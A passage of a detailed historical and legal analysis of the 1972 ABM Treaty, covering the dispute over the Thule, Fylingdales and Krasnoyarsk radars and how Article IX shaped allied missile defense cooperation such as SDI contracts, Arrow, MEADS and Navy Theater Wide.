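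Moscow does not appear to have made Article IX part of its formal case. Neither the statement of September 1988 nor an internal paper for the Soviet leadership dated November 21, 1987, cites the article. The internal paper, the National Security Archive's *Considerations on issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*, does describe Article VI as forbidding phased-array warning radars "outside the national territory", but those words come from Article IX, while Article VI refers to the periphery. The Soviet Foreign Ministry's protest of July 24, 1987, likewise said that the treaty barred such a new tracking system outside American territory. Soviet diplomats may have raised Article IX in the closed sessions of the commission. The American instructions of 1988 include a reply on the article for use in the Thule discussion, so American officials had either heard the charge or expected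 it.

The prepared reply was that the BMEWS radars "are not ABM radars" and could not substitute for them. The Soviet side had no good way to test the second claim. In draft instructions for the commission's October 1986 session, now in the Reagan Library's *Matlock Chron September 1986 (8)*, American officials wrote that comparing radars by their parameters or physical features would not reliably separate ABM radars from warning radars. They wanted to judge each radar by its relationship to other radars and weapons. In 1988 the Americans declined a Soviet proposal to agree on distinguishing features. They were also aggrieved because they had handed over technical data in 1979 and thought they had received nothing comparable.

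The same draft told the American commissioner, while pressing the Soviets about a nationwide defense, to avoid discussing the modernization of BMEWS or comparing PAVE PAWS with the long-range radar at Grand Forks. The Grand Forks radar had started as part of an ABM system and by then served as a warning radar, so a comparison would probably have raised the question of what, apart from location, distinguished an ABM radar from a warning radar.

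### Modernization by replacement

The United States defended the new radars as "modernization by replacement", an argument set out in the 1988 instructions. In Article VI each party had promised "not to deploy in the future" warning radars away from its periphery. On this argument, the promise applied only from 1972 and did not cover radars that already existed. Neither side had proposed any limit on modernizing those radars, and the treaty contained none, so modernization needed no express permission. The key step was the American reading that Article VI protected the Thule and Fylingdales sites for early warning, not merely the equipment that stood there in 1972. On that reading, putting a new radar on an old site was not a "deployment" under Article VI or Statement F.

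The instructions compared this with the treaty's treatment of ABM systems, which the parties could modernize and replace. Article VII expressly permitted that, but "subject to the provisions of this Treaty", so a party that replaced an ABM radar still had to keep the new one inside the permitted area and within the other limits. A secret understanding in the Standing Consultative Commission reportedly also used the phrase "modernization by replacement", but it dealt with ABM radars at ABM sites. The treaty's silence about replacing warning radars could mean that the parties were free to replace them or that they had no permission to. The comparison with Article VII doesn't settle which reading is right, or whether a replacement may move into a category that the treaty limits separately.

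A State Department memorandum of September 1988 pointed out that the clause on warning radars in Article VI "makes no reference to large phased-array radars". Replacing Thule's grids with another set of grids would therefore have raised the same question under Article VI as replacing them with a phased array. The switch to phased-array technology mattered only under Statement F. The American lawyers answered both objections by arguing that the treaty protected the site, so their whole defense depended on that argument.

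The treaty's text gives the site theory little support. Article VI is about deploying "radars", and the new radar at Thule did not exist in 1972. The American instructions also used a much stricter notion of deployment elsewhere. The Soviet Union had moved parts of two radars, which the Americans called Flat Twin and Pawn Shop, from its test range to an electronics plant near Gomel in Belarus. The United States held that the plant had begun an illegal deployment by building a base for one of them, even though the radar was not working. By that standard, putting up a ten-story radar would seem to count as deployment too. The site theory also has no natural boundary. Early reports wrongly placed the new Fylingdales radar several miles from the old one, but the treaty gave no rule for how far away a replacement could stand.

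Still, the Soviet reading was awkward, because both sides had wanted early warning to continue and the treaty was of unlimited duration. If no replacement was lawful, the three BMEWS stations would have worn out unless the Air Force kept their 1960 equipment running indefinitely on spare parts. A middle reading would have let the United States rebuild the stations with the older type of technology. Neither government proposed it, perhaps because hardly anyone still designed warning radars that way.

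The Americans had a better argument from the treaty's purpose than from its wording. They said the rules were meant to keep either party from putting large phased-array radars in its interior, where they could guide a defense, while preserving early warning. Thule and Fylingdales were so far from the targets that they would have added only a little to a defense of the United States, although the Clinton administration later included both radars in its plans for a national missile defense. Even so, nobody in the 1980s could have mistaken the two stations for the start of a nationwide system, which a chain of radars across Montana would have been.

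The instructions closed with an appeal to consistency. In several sessions of the commission, Soviet representatives had claimed a right to replace their own aging warning radars with phased arrays, and the Americans thought it illogical to deny the United States the same right. The argument was weaker than it looked, because Article VI already allowed new Soviet warning radars on the border if they faced outward. Only the Americans had to rely on a right of replacement, since no new warning radar in Greenland or England could meet the periphery rule. They kept the same argument in reserve for the radar at Clear, in the interior of Alaska, in case the Soviet side raised that site.

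### What American officials had thought earlier

The Reagan administration said that the Carter administration had already approved phased arrays at the two sites. It seems to have been referring to a low-level study that no senior official ever endorsed. William Perry, the undersecretary of defense responsible for treaty compliance at the time, said that he had never sanctioned the radars. In April 1980 Air Force witnesses told Congress that there was a decision against building them, partly because of "the potential ABM Treaty conflicts of a phased array deployment". The witnesses said only that there might be a conflict, not that such radars would be illegal. Their testimony is still the most damaging single piece of evidence against the American position, because they gave it three years before the dispute began, when they had no accusation to answer, and because a party's own conduct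 is one of the things lawyers use to interpret a treaty.

Perry later joined a critique by the Aspen Strategy Group, a circle of foreign policy specialists, which concluded in 1986 that the treaty did not provide "a strong legal base" for the new radars. The group reasoned that permission to modernize does not allow a party to move a weapon from a loosely limited category into a strictly limited one. By that reasoning, a party could not, for example, replace a fixed ABM radar with a mobile one and call it modernization. Brent Scowcroft, one of the group's chairmen, became President George H. W. Bush's national security adviser in 1989, but the Bush administration kept rejecting the Soviet charges.

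The Americans who had negotiated the treaty disagreed about whether the new radars violated it. Gerard Smith, who had led the delegation, thought they probably did, as did its legal adviser, John Rhinelander, and its executive secretary, Raymond Garthoff. Sidney Graybeal, another member, strongly defended both radars. His view carries some weight because he was later the first American commissioner in the Standing Consultative Commission and knew how the two sides had handled replacement there. The negotiating record was still secret in 1990, so outsiders could not check their views against it.

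In 1987, Rhinelander rated the radars on a scale from zero for perfect compliance to 100 for the clearest violation, putting Thule at about 60 and Fylingdales at about 70. The orientation rule is one plausible reason for the gap. Thule's two faces left a third of the horizon uncovered, while Fylingdales's three faces covered all of it, so that radar had no outward orientation. The Fylingdales radar was also going into a new building, and Thule's used an old platform. These scores seem about right. The ordinary meaning of Article VI and Statement F favors the Soviet side, but the treaty does not mention replacement, which leaves enough room for a government to defend the radars in good faith.

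### Krasnoyarsk and the offered trade

The Krasnoyarsk radar had no comparable excuse. Its two ten-story buildings stood in Siberia, more than 700 kilometers from the nearest Soviet border, and it faced northeast across 4,600 kilometers of Soviet territory. Soviet officials claimed the exception for space tracking. American analysts answered that the radar's faces pointed low, toward the horizon, which suits a warning radar but is poor for tracking satellites. The radar could not have observed Soviet spacecraft launches or landings at the existing ranges, or the first orbit of an American satellite launched from Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, but it did fill a large gap in the Soviet warning network.

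Some Soviet officials knew this. In a note of December 24, 1986, published by the National Security Archive, the Communist Party official Vitaly Katayev wrote that the radar "indeed contradicts" Article VI because its antenna faced inland. The Soviet government kept telling the Americans that the radar was for tracking spacecraft.

In 1985 Soviet negotiators offered to stop building Krasnoyarsk if the United States stopped work at Thule and gave up its plans for Fylingdales. The Americans rejected the offer at once. Lord Trefgarne, a British minister, described the same terms to the House of Lords in October 1986 (Hansard 1986). The bargain favored the Soviet Union, which would have halted an illegal radar without taking it down, keeping much of the time it had gained. The United States would have given up two projects for which it had some legal grounds. Accepting would also have implied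 that the three radars were legally equivalent, and the American legal argument depended on their being different.

Soviet proposals kept changing over the next two years. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records a suggestion by the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov, an adviser to Gorbachev, to Reagan's arms control adviser Paul Nitze that the two sides accept all three radars as they were. Velikhov added that Krasnoyarsk was not operating. Nitze replied that waiting until a radar worked would defeat the purpose of the rule, which was to give warning years ahead. The leadership paper of November 1987 proposed mothballing all three. By then the new Thule radar was in service and crews were already pulling down the old one, so mothballing the new one would have left that part of the Arctic uncovered. The signers, who included Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze and Defense Minister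 Dmitry Yazov, had two fallbacks. The first was to halt work at Krasnoyarsk for more than a year if the Americans did the same in Britain and agreed to talks. The last resort was to dismantle the equipment at Krasnoyarsk if both sides agreed not to leave the treaty for ten years.

The American answer hardened in 1988. In July Reagan's advisers were split over whether to declare Krasnoyarsk a "material breach", Powell told him in *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Powell)*. Such a finding could have freed the United States to suspend some of its own obligations. The instructions for the August review told the delegation to reject any trade for Thule and Fylingdales and to say the situations were "in no way analogous".

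In Geneva, Soviet officials privately made concessions that they did not make in public. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the review describes a series of lunches between William Burns, the director of the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, and Viktor Karpov, who headed arms control at the Soviet Foreign Ministry. On August 24, Karpov conceded that the radar was in the wrong place. He offered to fit it with baffles that would limit its beam to space tracking and to allow American inspection. Six days later he suggested that the two countries might run it together. Burns insisted on demolition because neither scheme would restore the lead time that the treaty was meant to protect. Karpov also said that a faction in the Kremlin strongly opposed destroying the radar. According to the State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation to the Nuclear and Space Talks in Geneva*,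 another Soviet delegate, Roslyakov, called the radar "a stupid mistake" and said that his side had essentially dropped the link to Thule and Fylingdales.

That was truer of the private talks than of the public record. In its statement the Soviet delegation still described both radars as violations, but it now set a different condition for Krasnoyarsk. It offered to dismantle the equipment if the Americans would agree to observe the treaty "in the form in which it was signed in 1972", a condition aimed at Reagan's broad reading of the treaty and his missile defense program. The American delegation complained of "unacceptable demands" in the United States' *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988) and said that no new agreement on strategic arms was possible while the radar stood. A Pentagon-led study of possible responses was to run until November 1, and an official said in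 the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says* (1988) that a drastic decision just before the presidential election was very unlikely.

In September 1989 the Soviet Union agreed to take down the Krasnoyarsk radar without getting any concession on Thule or Fylingdales. The American refusal to trade had worked, partly because the Soviet position on Krasnoyarsk was so poor and partly because Gorbachev wanted the arms agreements that the radar was holding up. Although the United States' own legal position was doubtful, it needed to show only that Thule was less plainly unlawful than Krasnoyarsk.

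### The host governments

According to Kristensen's *Greenland, Denmark and the Debate on Missile Defense* (2004), a 1951 agreement with Denmark let the United States do more or less as it liked inside its defense areas in Greenland, though in practice it consulted Copenhagen before major changes.

The new radar became a political issue in Denmark in early 1987, a few months before it went into service. Newspapers and members of parliament made conflicting claims about what it could do, and the main fear was that it would serve Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). A broad majority in parliament adopted a resolution that let construction go ahead but said the radar should not be used for SDI or in an ABM system. This asked for something the treaty did not, since Article VI restricted where a warning radar could stand but not who could receive its data. Parliament had no obvious way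 to check that the Americans were complying, because the radar's tracking data went to American commands over American lines.

Fischer (1993), in *The Modernization of the US Radar Installation at Thule, Greenland*, later checked the Danish claims against Air Force testimony to Congress and concluded that the radar was unlikely to be of much use to a missile defense and that the modernization had not violated the spirit of the treaty. According to Fischer, its purpose was to provide better data on the size and targets of an attack, which a government would need in order to fight a nuclear war in stages instead of responding with everything at once. The radar could also track satellites, and its data might have helped an anti-satellite weapon. Fischer worked for the Danish Ministry of Defence, which had an interest in the first conclusion. But the point about nuclear war-fighting was awkward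 for the ministry, which makes the rest more believable.

Greenlanders also worried that a warning station was a likely target in a nuclear war. They had won home rule in 1979, but Copenhagen still decided foreign and security policy. Kristensen writes that the argument over the radar gave the home-rule government its first legitimate opportunity to demand a say in security decisions that affected Greenland. The legislature set up a committee on foreign and security policy. Older grievances contributed to the demand, above all the forced removal of the Inughuit, the local Inuit, from their hunting grounds near the base in 1953. Ussarqak Qujaukitsoq, who represented the area in the legislature and had been evicted as a child, told the Los Angeles Times that people there had no information about the new radar.

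The British government openly took the American side. Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher told the House of Commons in June 1986 that the Soviet Union had "a case to answer" on Krasnoyarsk, according to Hansard. Trefgarne told the Lords that Fylingdales and Krasnoyarsk were not comparable, because Fylingdales had been a warning station long before the treaty, and that the government was satisfied that any modernization would conform to American obligations. He said Britain had made this clear to the Soviet authorities directly. The government may have been less certain in private. *Reagan’s brolly; Gorbachev’s Galoshes*, a press report of January 1986, said the Foreign Office doubted whether Krasnoyarsk was technically a breach. Britain was about to host a radar of the same type, so it had some reason to be careful about how strictly the treaty was interpreted.

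Britain also influenced the American wording. The 1988 instructions contain a separate passage on Fylingdales, labeled as approved by the British. It makes only three points: that the station existed before the treaty, that the treaty does not address modernization of such stations, and that the work would therefore be consistent with American obligations. The claim that Article VI protected sites and the argument about Statement F appear only in the American text. The shorter version committed Britain to less and would have been easier to defend in the Commons.

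### The visits of 1990

After Krasnoyarsk, Shevardnadze called for inspections of Thule and Fylingdales and no longer repeated the earlier Soviet calls to dismantle them. The United States had not agreed to a 1988 Soviet request to send representatives to Thule, but in February 1990 it allowed Soviet experts to visit both sites as a confidence-building measure, without conceding any legal point. The experts could see what equipment was there and which way it faced, but the United States had argued in 1986 and 1988 that such features could not settle whether a radar was suited to missile defense.

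The United States and the Soviet Union never agreed on whether the radars complied with the treaty. Neither had much reason to seek agreement once the Krasnoyarsk radar was being dismantled and the Thule radar was complete. The Fylingdales radar went into service in 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

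## Joint research and missile defense programs with allies

While American and Soviet diplomats argued about Thule and Fylingdales, the Reagan administration asked allied companies and laboratories to help with research for SDI, its missile defense program. The United States had kept the disputed radars, but joint research moved money, equipment and technical knowledge between countries. Officials in Washington therefore had to work out what the bans on transferring components and blueprints allowed.

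### The agreements of 1985 to 1987

In March 1985 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger invited 18 countries to take part in SDI research. Most belonged to NATO, and the others were Israel, Japan, Australia and South Korea. He wanted answers within 60 days and asked for no money. The Pentagon wanted allied expertise in fields such as optics and particle beams, and the administration also hoped for a political endorsement of SDI. Australia, Canada, Denmark, France, the Netherlands and Norway declined to join as governments. Britain signed a memorandum of understanding in December 1985, West Germany in March 1986, Israel in May, Italy in September and Japan in July 1987.

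The memoranda made contracts possible but did not guarantee any. Britain had asked for about $1.5 billion of work. When the two governments settled on 18 fields of research in October 1985, Defence Secretary Michael Heseltine said that Weinberger had not guaranteed that sum, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Britain, U.S. Reach ‘Star Wars’ Accord*. Heseltine still expected British firms to receive work on that scale, but five years later they had won about $95 million.

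The texts of the agreements were secret. In December 1985 the British government told the Commons that Weinberger had offered cooperation consistent with American obligations under the ABM Treaty (Hansard 1985). By May 1986 George Younger, Heseltine's successor, had given the details only to the Defence Select Committee, on a classified basis (Hansard 1986). The Pentagon also kept the terms of the West German agreement secret (Los Angeles Times 1986). *U.S., Japan OK ‘Star Wars’ Pact* (Los Angeles Times 1987) reported that the Japanese agreement had classified arrangements on information security, technology transfer and the right to use results. Soviet officials would have needed to see these arrangements to judge whether the United States was complying with Article IX, and most legislators in the allied countries could not see them either.

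### The line at component level

In 1985 the Pentagon told Congress that it could cooperate with allies on "data and technology short of ABM component level". It also promised that the United States would not use its allies to do what the treaty forbade it to do itself. Article IX alone would have let an allied company build a prototype space-based interceptor, which Article V barred the United States from developing, and sell the results to the Pentagon. The promise ruled this out as a matter of American policy.

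The reach of the ban on transferring components depended on what counted as a component. The Pentagon acknowledged that the treaty did not define subcomponents, and it concluded that the treaty did not limit them. On that view, a complete interceptor was a component, but its rocket motor or its seeker, the device in the nose that finds the target, was not. Blueprints were a separate problem because Agreed Statement G covered documents specially worked out for building a component, which could include a drawing of a seeker. In 1987 the Pentagon told Congress that it had adopted guidelines for exchanges with allies that covered both bans, but it described the guidelines only in general terms.

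The treaty listed interceptors, launchers and radars as components, but not lasers or particle beams. Pentagon reviewers treated such a device as a component if it could substitute for one of the three. The Reagan administration argued that the treaty allowed more than this, but it ran SDI under the narrower reading. An ally could therefore help with the physics of a laser weapon but could not receive one able to replace an interceptor.

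The Pentagon also insisted on judging compliance by what a device could do, because judging intent might lead to a different standard for each side. This principle was meant for comparisons with the Soviet Union, but it mattered for allies too. An interceptor that an ally wanted only for use against its neighbors' missiles could still be a problem under the treaty if it was able to stop strategic ones.

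The Pentagon had set up its compliance review in 1972, after the signing of the SALT agreements, and assigned responsibilities in a directive of January 1973. Each military service certified its own compliance every quarter. The under secretary of defense for research and engineering ruled on doubtful cases, with advice from the Pentagon's general counsel. A program that reasonably raised a question could not begin testing, prototype construction or deployment until he cleared it. By 1987 the under secretary for acquisition had taken over this role, so the official responsible for buying weapons also decided whether they complied with the treaty. These checks worked better for American weapons programs than for exports, because a technical drawing could go to an ally long before any testing. The guidelines on exchanges therefore had to cover such transfers.

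### What the allies worked on

By December 1986 allied firms and laboratories had received about $94 million in major SDI contracts, roughly half of it in West Germany. By October 1990 the total was about $479 million, and more than half had gone to Israel.

| Country | SDI memorandum | Contracts by December 1986 | Contracts by October 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | May 1986 | $10.8 million | $252.2 million |
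| Britain | December 1985 | $28.9 million | $95.2 million |
| West Germany | March 1986 | $48.2 million | $76.8 million |
| Italy | September 1986 | $2.3 million | $15.8 million |
| Netherlands | None | $40,000 | $14.3 million |
| France | None | $3.4 million | $13.4 million |
| Canada | None | None listed | $7.4 million |
| Japan | July 1987 | None listed | $3.8 million |
| Belgium | None | $90,000 | $367,000 |
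| Denmark | None | None listed | $28,000 |

Much of this work did not come close to violating Article IX. Britain's Culham Laboratory developed an ion source for a neutral particle beam, a weapon meant to damage missiles with a stream of fast atoms, and the American prime contractor chose it for a planned experiment in space. The technology moved from Britain to the United States, so Article IX did not apply, although Article V limited what the Americans could do with it. Other British teams wrote software to combine data from different sensors, and the treaty did not list computers as components.

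Under a July 1987 agreement, the SDI office supplied the Netherlands with an electromagnetic launcher, a gun that drives its projectile with electric current. Dutch engineers began testing it in 1988 and later redesigned it. The laboratory version was far from being able to stop strategic missiles, but if such a gun had been developed into a weapon that could, it would have been an ABM component under the Pentagon's substitution test.

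Italy's contract for a radar seeker with a fold-out antenna came closer to what Article IX prohibited. The Pentagon wanted the seeker to find and follow warheads outside the atmosphere, which a long-range ABM interceptor must also do. But it funded the work as theater defense research, the seeker was only part of an interceptor, and the Italians were supplying the design to the Americans. Any documents the Americans sent to Italy, such as detailed specifications for fitting the seeker into an interceptor, carried more risk of violating the treaty.

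American law and secrecy limited the allies' share of SDI work at least as much as Article IX did. Congress forbade the Pentagon to reserve SDI money for foreign firms, and in 1987 it put further conditions on contracts with them. The American government received rights to use whatever contractors developed, while the contractors' own rights depended on security rules and the terms of their contracts. The Christian Science Monitor's *Small share of US 'star wars' contracts roils Europe* quoted Ivo Daalder, a researcher studying SDI's effects on NATO, on European resentment that Washington had used the prospect of large contracts to win political support. By mid-1988 Japan had signed a memorandum but received no contracts, while France, Canada, Belgium and the Netherlands had contracts without having signed one.

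An ally also had little say over who later used its research. In December 1988 Lord Kennet asked the British government whether it had made sure that British studies of theater defense would not be used in a joint American and Israeli project, according to Hansard (1988). Lord Glenarthur, the minister, replied that the project was a matter for the American and Israeli governments.

### Israel's Arrow interceptor

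The best-funded project was Arrow, a ground-based Israeli interceptor whose explosive warhead would throw debris into the path of an incoming missile. The United States and Israel signed an agreement on it in June 1988. The first phase cost $158 million, of which the United States paid 80 percent, and a second agreement in June 1991 added $270 million, with an American share of 72 percent, according to *Defending Israel Against Missile Attack* (Spring 1991). The total American contribution was therefore about $320 million. Spring was an analyst at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research organization.

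The Pentagon had no plans to buy Arrow for its own forces. The United States was paying for an interceptor that Israel would design, test and field, and Article IX did not mention funding. If Arrow had been an ABM system, the arrangement would have been much harder to defend under a ban on assistance like the one in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Israel funded and developed the rest of the Arrow system, including the fire control radar, launch control center and fire control center, according to *Statement of Brigadier General Emery, USAF* (Emery, 1997). Emery was a deputy at the Ballistic Missile Defense Organization, the Pentagon office that succeeded the SDI organization. The radar would have been the most sensitive item for the United States to supply, since radars were one of the three components listed in the treaty. Under a March 1996 agreement, the two countries went on to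 test the interceptor with the Israeli equipment and to build a link between Arrow and American theater defenses.

Lieutenant General Malcolm O'Neill, the director of the U.S. missile defense organization, said in July 1995 that cooperation also let the United States control the transfer of sensitive technology to third parties, according to the Washington Institute (1995). He put the value of Israeli contracts since the mid-1980s at more than $600 million.

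All of this depended on classifying Arrow as a theater defense. The treaty set no speed or range at which a missile became strategic. According to *Theater Ballistic Missile Defense* (Greenburg, 1995), John Foster, a Pentagon official, told the Senate in 1972 that the Pentagon would regard a defensive system as tested in an ABM mode if it was tested against a target that flew faster than 2 kilometers per second or higher than 40 kilometers. This standard, which became known as the "Foster Box", was internal American guidance, and the Soviet Union had never agreed to it.

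A missile's range determines the lowest speed it needs. Ignoring air resistance and the Earth's rotation, the speed is:

v = 7.9 km/s × √(2s ÷ (1 + s)), where s = sin(range ÷ 12,742 km)

Here 12,742 kilometers is the Earth's diameter, and the angle is in radians. The formula gives these approximate speeds:

| Missile | Range | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Scud | 300 km | 1.7 km/s |
| Any missile at Foster's speed limit | 420 km | 2.0 km/s |
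| CSS-2, which China sold to Saudi Arabia | 2,190 km | 4.3 km/s |
| SS-N-6, a Soviet submarine missile | 3,000 km | 4.9 km/s |
| Typical ICBM | 10,000 km | 7.2 km/s |

Foster's speed limit of 2 kilometers per second was therefore very low for the Middle East. The Al Hussein, a lengthened Scud that Iraq fired at Israel in 1991, needed a speed of about 2.4 kilometers per second to reach its range of around 600 kilometers. The 40-kilometer altitude limit was stricter still, since an ordinary Scud climbs to about 75 kilometers at full range. Neither limit had much to do with Israel's needs. Greenburg explains that the Pentagon chose the altitude to challenge Soviet air-defense tests and the speed with its own future Patriot missile in mind.

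Israel was not a party to the treaty and could test Arrow against any target. But the treaty's definition covered interceptors "of a type tested in an ABM mode" without specifying who had to do the testing. If Israel had fired Arrow at a target with the speed and path of a strategic missile, Arrow could have counted as an ABM interceptor that the United States was helping to build.

Spring thought the problem was unavoidable. Israel needed protection against the CSS-2, and an interceptor that could stop a CSS-2 could also stop an SS-N-6, which counted as strategic because the Interim Agreement of 1972 limited it. The speeds in the table partly support this argument. The SS-N-6 is only about 15 percent faster than the CSS-2 at the range Spring gave, and other estimates of the CSS-2's range are higher. But that alone does not make Arrow an ABM system. Being able to hit the slowest strategic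 missile is far from being able to stop ICBMs. Arrow batteries in Israel also could not protect the United States, so they posed little military danger to Moscow, even though they raised a difficult legal question under Article IX.

### Sharing satellite warnings

Spring also feared that linking Arrow to American satellites would violate Article IX. The link would make Arrow work better by giving its crews warning of incoming missiles. Spring called for Congress to instruct the Pentagon to arrange it and, if necessary, for the United States to leave the treaty. He admitted that experts did not agree that the link would be a violation.

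The legal case against the Israeli link was weak. The warning satellites would have remained American, and Article IX barred the transfer of components, not of information. The satellites detected the heat of a launch and roughly predicted where the warhead would land, which helped a crew point its radar and get ready. They could not track the cold warhead through space or guide an interceptor to it, so they did not replace a radar. Washington does not appear to have published a ruling on the link.

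Spring's fear was not borne out in practice. In April 1996 the United States began sending real-time warnings of theater missile launches to NATO and Japan. Emery told Congress in 1997 that the system was working at NATO's military headquarters and at several national sites. The arrangement let allied commanders benefit from satellites they could not have built themselves, and the treaty stayed in force.

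Brilliant Eyes, a more capable satellite that the Pentagon was planning, would have been a harder case because it would follow missiles in flight and supply tracking data to defenses. In 1991 the Pentagon had told Congress that allies' theater defenses might receive data from sensors in space. If such data were good enough to launch and steer an interceptor without a radar, the satellite would be replacing the radar and could count as an ABM component under the substitution test. Even then, the main obstacle would have been Article V, which banned space-based components. Article IX would have been relevant only if the United States had handed over the satellite or stationed part of the system abroad.

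### Germany, Italy and MEADS

The Gulf War and the end of the Cold War changed what the allies wanted from missile defense. In January 1991 President George H. W. Bush redirected SDI toward defense against limited attacks, and by 1995 theater defenses received about 80 percent of the American missile defense budget. Most of the new joint programs dealt with defenses against shorter-range missiles. Article IX restricted these defenses far less than strategic ones.

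Patriot shows how much cooperation Article IX allowed. The United States had developed it to shoot down aircraft and later modified it to hit short-range ballistic missiles. In 1997 the German air force operated 36 Patriot squadrons, 12 of them American-owned units that protected American bases. Japan was building an upgraded Patriot under license, so Japanese firms were working from American manufacturing plans for a missile interceptor. Handing over those plans would have clearly breached Agreed Statement G if Patriot had been an ABM component, but it was lawful because the United States classified Patriot as a theater and air-defense system.

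The Medium Extended Air Defense System (MEADS) went further, because the allies would develop it together from the start. It merged an American, a German and an Italian project into a mobile system that could protect moving troops against aircraft, cruise missiles and short-range ballistic missiles from any direction. Under the mid-1995 plan, the United States would pay 50 percent, France and Germany 20 percent each and Italy 10 percent. France was not ready to commit money, and the split for the first phase became 60 percent for the United States, 25 for Germany and 15 for Italy. According to Emery, the Pentagon had estimated in 1993 that a purely American system would cost $3.1 billion to develop. Sharing the work and reusing earlier American research lowered the estimate to $2.1 billion.

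The United States, Germany and Italy decided together what MEADS should do, but each party to the ABM Treaty judged its own compliance, so only the Pentagon had to determine whether the system could stop strategic missiles. This was easy because MEADS was designed against the slowest class of ballistic missile. Greenburg lists MEADS among American theater programs and notes that some observers thought such systems might violate the treaty, but that concern applies poorly to MEADS. As long as the partners kept it to short ranges, the treaty gave the United States no reason to withhold technology from Germany or Italy, and any limits came from American secrecy and export rules.

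### Japan and the objections from Beijing and Moscow

Japanese firms took part in an American study of defenses for the western Pacific from 1988 to 1993, and in May 1993 Washington proposed joint development. After five years of preliminary work, the Japanese government decided in December 1998 to join research on Navy Theater Wide, a system of ship-based interceptors. The two defense ministries signed a memorandum in August 1999. According to the summary in *TMD and Northeast Asian Security* (Ogawa 2001), it covered the design of four parts of the interceptor: the infrared seeker, the warhead that destroys its target by collision, the second-stage motor and the nose cone. Japan would also build a trial version of the seeker.

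Whether or not the negotiators intended it, the choice of parts was consistent with the old limit on transferring components, since Japan was not getting a complete interceptor. The blueprints were more sensitive because the two countries were working on the most specialized parts of a missile that would hit its target outside the atmosphere, and engineers on both sides needed each other's designs to make the parts fit.

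China, North Korea and Russia objected. According to Ogawa, a Japanese security analyst, critics said that Navy Theater Wide could shoot down strategic missiles and that the United States would breach the ABM Treaty by transferring the technology to Japan. Chinese critics also had objections unrelated to Article IX, mainly the fear that Japanese ships could help defend Taiwan. Ogawa replied that the 1997 agreements forbade deploying any theater defense that posed a realistic threat to another party's strategic forces. He also thought it was too early to tell whether the interceptor could pose such a threat, because the joint work was only a feasibility study.

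The second reply was fair at the time, though it would no longer hold once the research succeeded. The first was weaker because it addressed deployment, while the objection was about transfer, and a country that has received a design keeps it even if nobody deploys the weapon. It also did not reassure China, because the 1997 test protected the forces of parties to the treaty, and China was not a party. A defense too small to threaten Russia's large arsenal might pass the test and still threaten China's much smaller one.

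The charge of a breach depended on showing that Navy Theater Wide was an ABM system. If it was, the United States was already violating Article V, whether or not Japan took part, because that article banned the development of sea-based ABM systems. Of the three objectors, only Russia had a treaty right to press the charge.

### Too strict or too loose

The history of these programs gives little support to the complaint that Article IX kept allies defenseless. Spring wanted Arrow in service by 1996, but the version Israel meant to deploy made its first successful intercept in August of that year, so engineering seems to have held Arrow back more than the treaty did. The United States also paid most of the cost, shared warning data and licensed Patriot production. Congress, which Spring had asked to set goals for Arrow, used the Ballistic Missile Defense Act of 1995 to urge the president to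 cooperate with allies on developing, deploying and operating missile defenses. The act became law in early 1996 as part of that fiscal year's defense authorization.

The complaint was more reasonable in the 1980s. The Soviet missile that most worried West Germany was the SS-20, with a range of about 5,000 kilometers and a speed of nearly 6 kilometers per second. An interceptor that could stop it could almost certainly have stopped the slower SS-N-6. The United States could not have sold such an interceptor to an ally without a serious dispute over Article IX, even though the SS-20 could not reach most of the United States. But no such interceptor was for sale, and the Soviet Union destroyed its SS-20s under a treaty signed in 1987.

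Some critics had the opposite worry, that the United States could build forbidden technology under the label of theater defense. In 1987 the Pentagon told Congress that parts of the last layer of a defense against long-range missiles could be adapted to stop shorter-range ones, and it planned to pass SDI results to the Army's theater program. Nothing physical prevented theater technology from being used in long-range defenses in turn. The Pentagon itself decided which work to classify as theater defense, and that classification also determined whether blueprints could go abroad.

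However, an allied program would have let the United States get around Article IX in a way that harmed Russia only if it strengthened American defenses against Russian missiles. MEADS could protect an army in the field, and Arrow guarded Israel with missiles that the Pentagon did not intend to buy. Navy Theater Wide is the best evidence for the critics, because the U.S. Navy wanted the same interceptor, ships could carry it anywhere, and its Japanese parts would have gone into American missiles too.

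Greenburg, a Navy lieutenant, concluded that theater defenses and the treaty were compatible. He recommended that the United States unilaterally update Foster's 1972 limits to match the speed of modern strategic missiles. That would have settled the question for the Pentagon's lawyers, but Moscow could still have rejected the new limits. Since 1993, the Clinton administration had been seeking a dividing line that Russia would accept.

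## The 1997 agreements on theater defenses and the Soviet successor states

The Clinton administration needed a line between theater defenses and ABM systems because American forces would use theater defenses mostly abroad. If a theater interceptor counted as an ABM component, Article IX barred the United States from stationing it in South Korea or selling it to Saudi Arabia. Article V was a bigger obstacle because it banned mobile and sea-based ABM systems outright. The Soviet Union's collapse had also left warning radars and an ABM test range in newly independent countries, and it was unclear what Article IX meant by "national territory" for a party that had dissolved. Five governments signed agreements on both problems in New York on September 26, 1997, but they never took effect.

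### The Global Protection System

Before those talks began, the United States and Russia briefly considered a joint missile defense. In January 1992 Yeltsin offered to build and operate one with the United States in place of SDI. Lepingwell (1992), in *A Russian Reversal on SDI*, attributed the offer mainly to economics. Russia's 1992 budget cut weapons procurement by some 80 percent and military research by about 30 percent, and a joint program would have kept its missile industry at work. Russia also had a military reason, since missiles fired from the Middle East could reach it but not the United States. Many officers still distrusted the idea. Lepingwell thought Russian support might depend heavily on American money and technology. On a literal reading, however, Article IX barred the United States from giving ABM components to any other state, including Russia.

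In the *Joint United States-Russian Statement on a Global Protection System* of June 17, 1992, Bush and Yeltsin agreed to work on the concept "together with allies and other interested states". They set up a high-level group to explore a shared early-warning center, cooperation on defense technology, and "possible changes to existing treaties". The warning center posed little difficulty, since Article IX did not cover data. But under the existing text, allies could hardly have taken a full part in joint development of a defense against long-range missiles.

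*Toward U.S.-Russian Strategic Defense* (Savelyev 1992) listed Article IX and Agreed Statement G among the obstacles to a joint system. Savelyev, a Moscow arms control specialist who favored the system, wanted the two governments to replace the treaty instead of amending it. He argued that they had already breached Article X by agreeing to work toward a system the treaty forbade. That goes too far, because the June statement committed them only to developing a concept and exploring the legal changes it would need.

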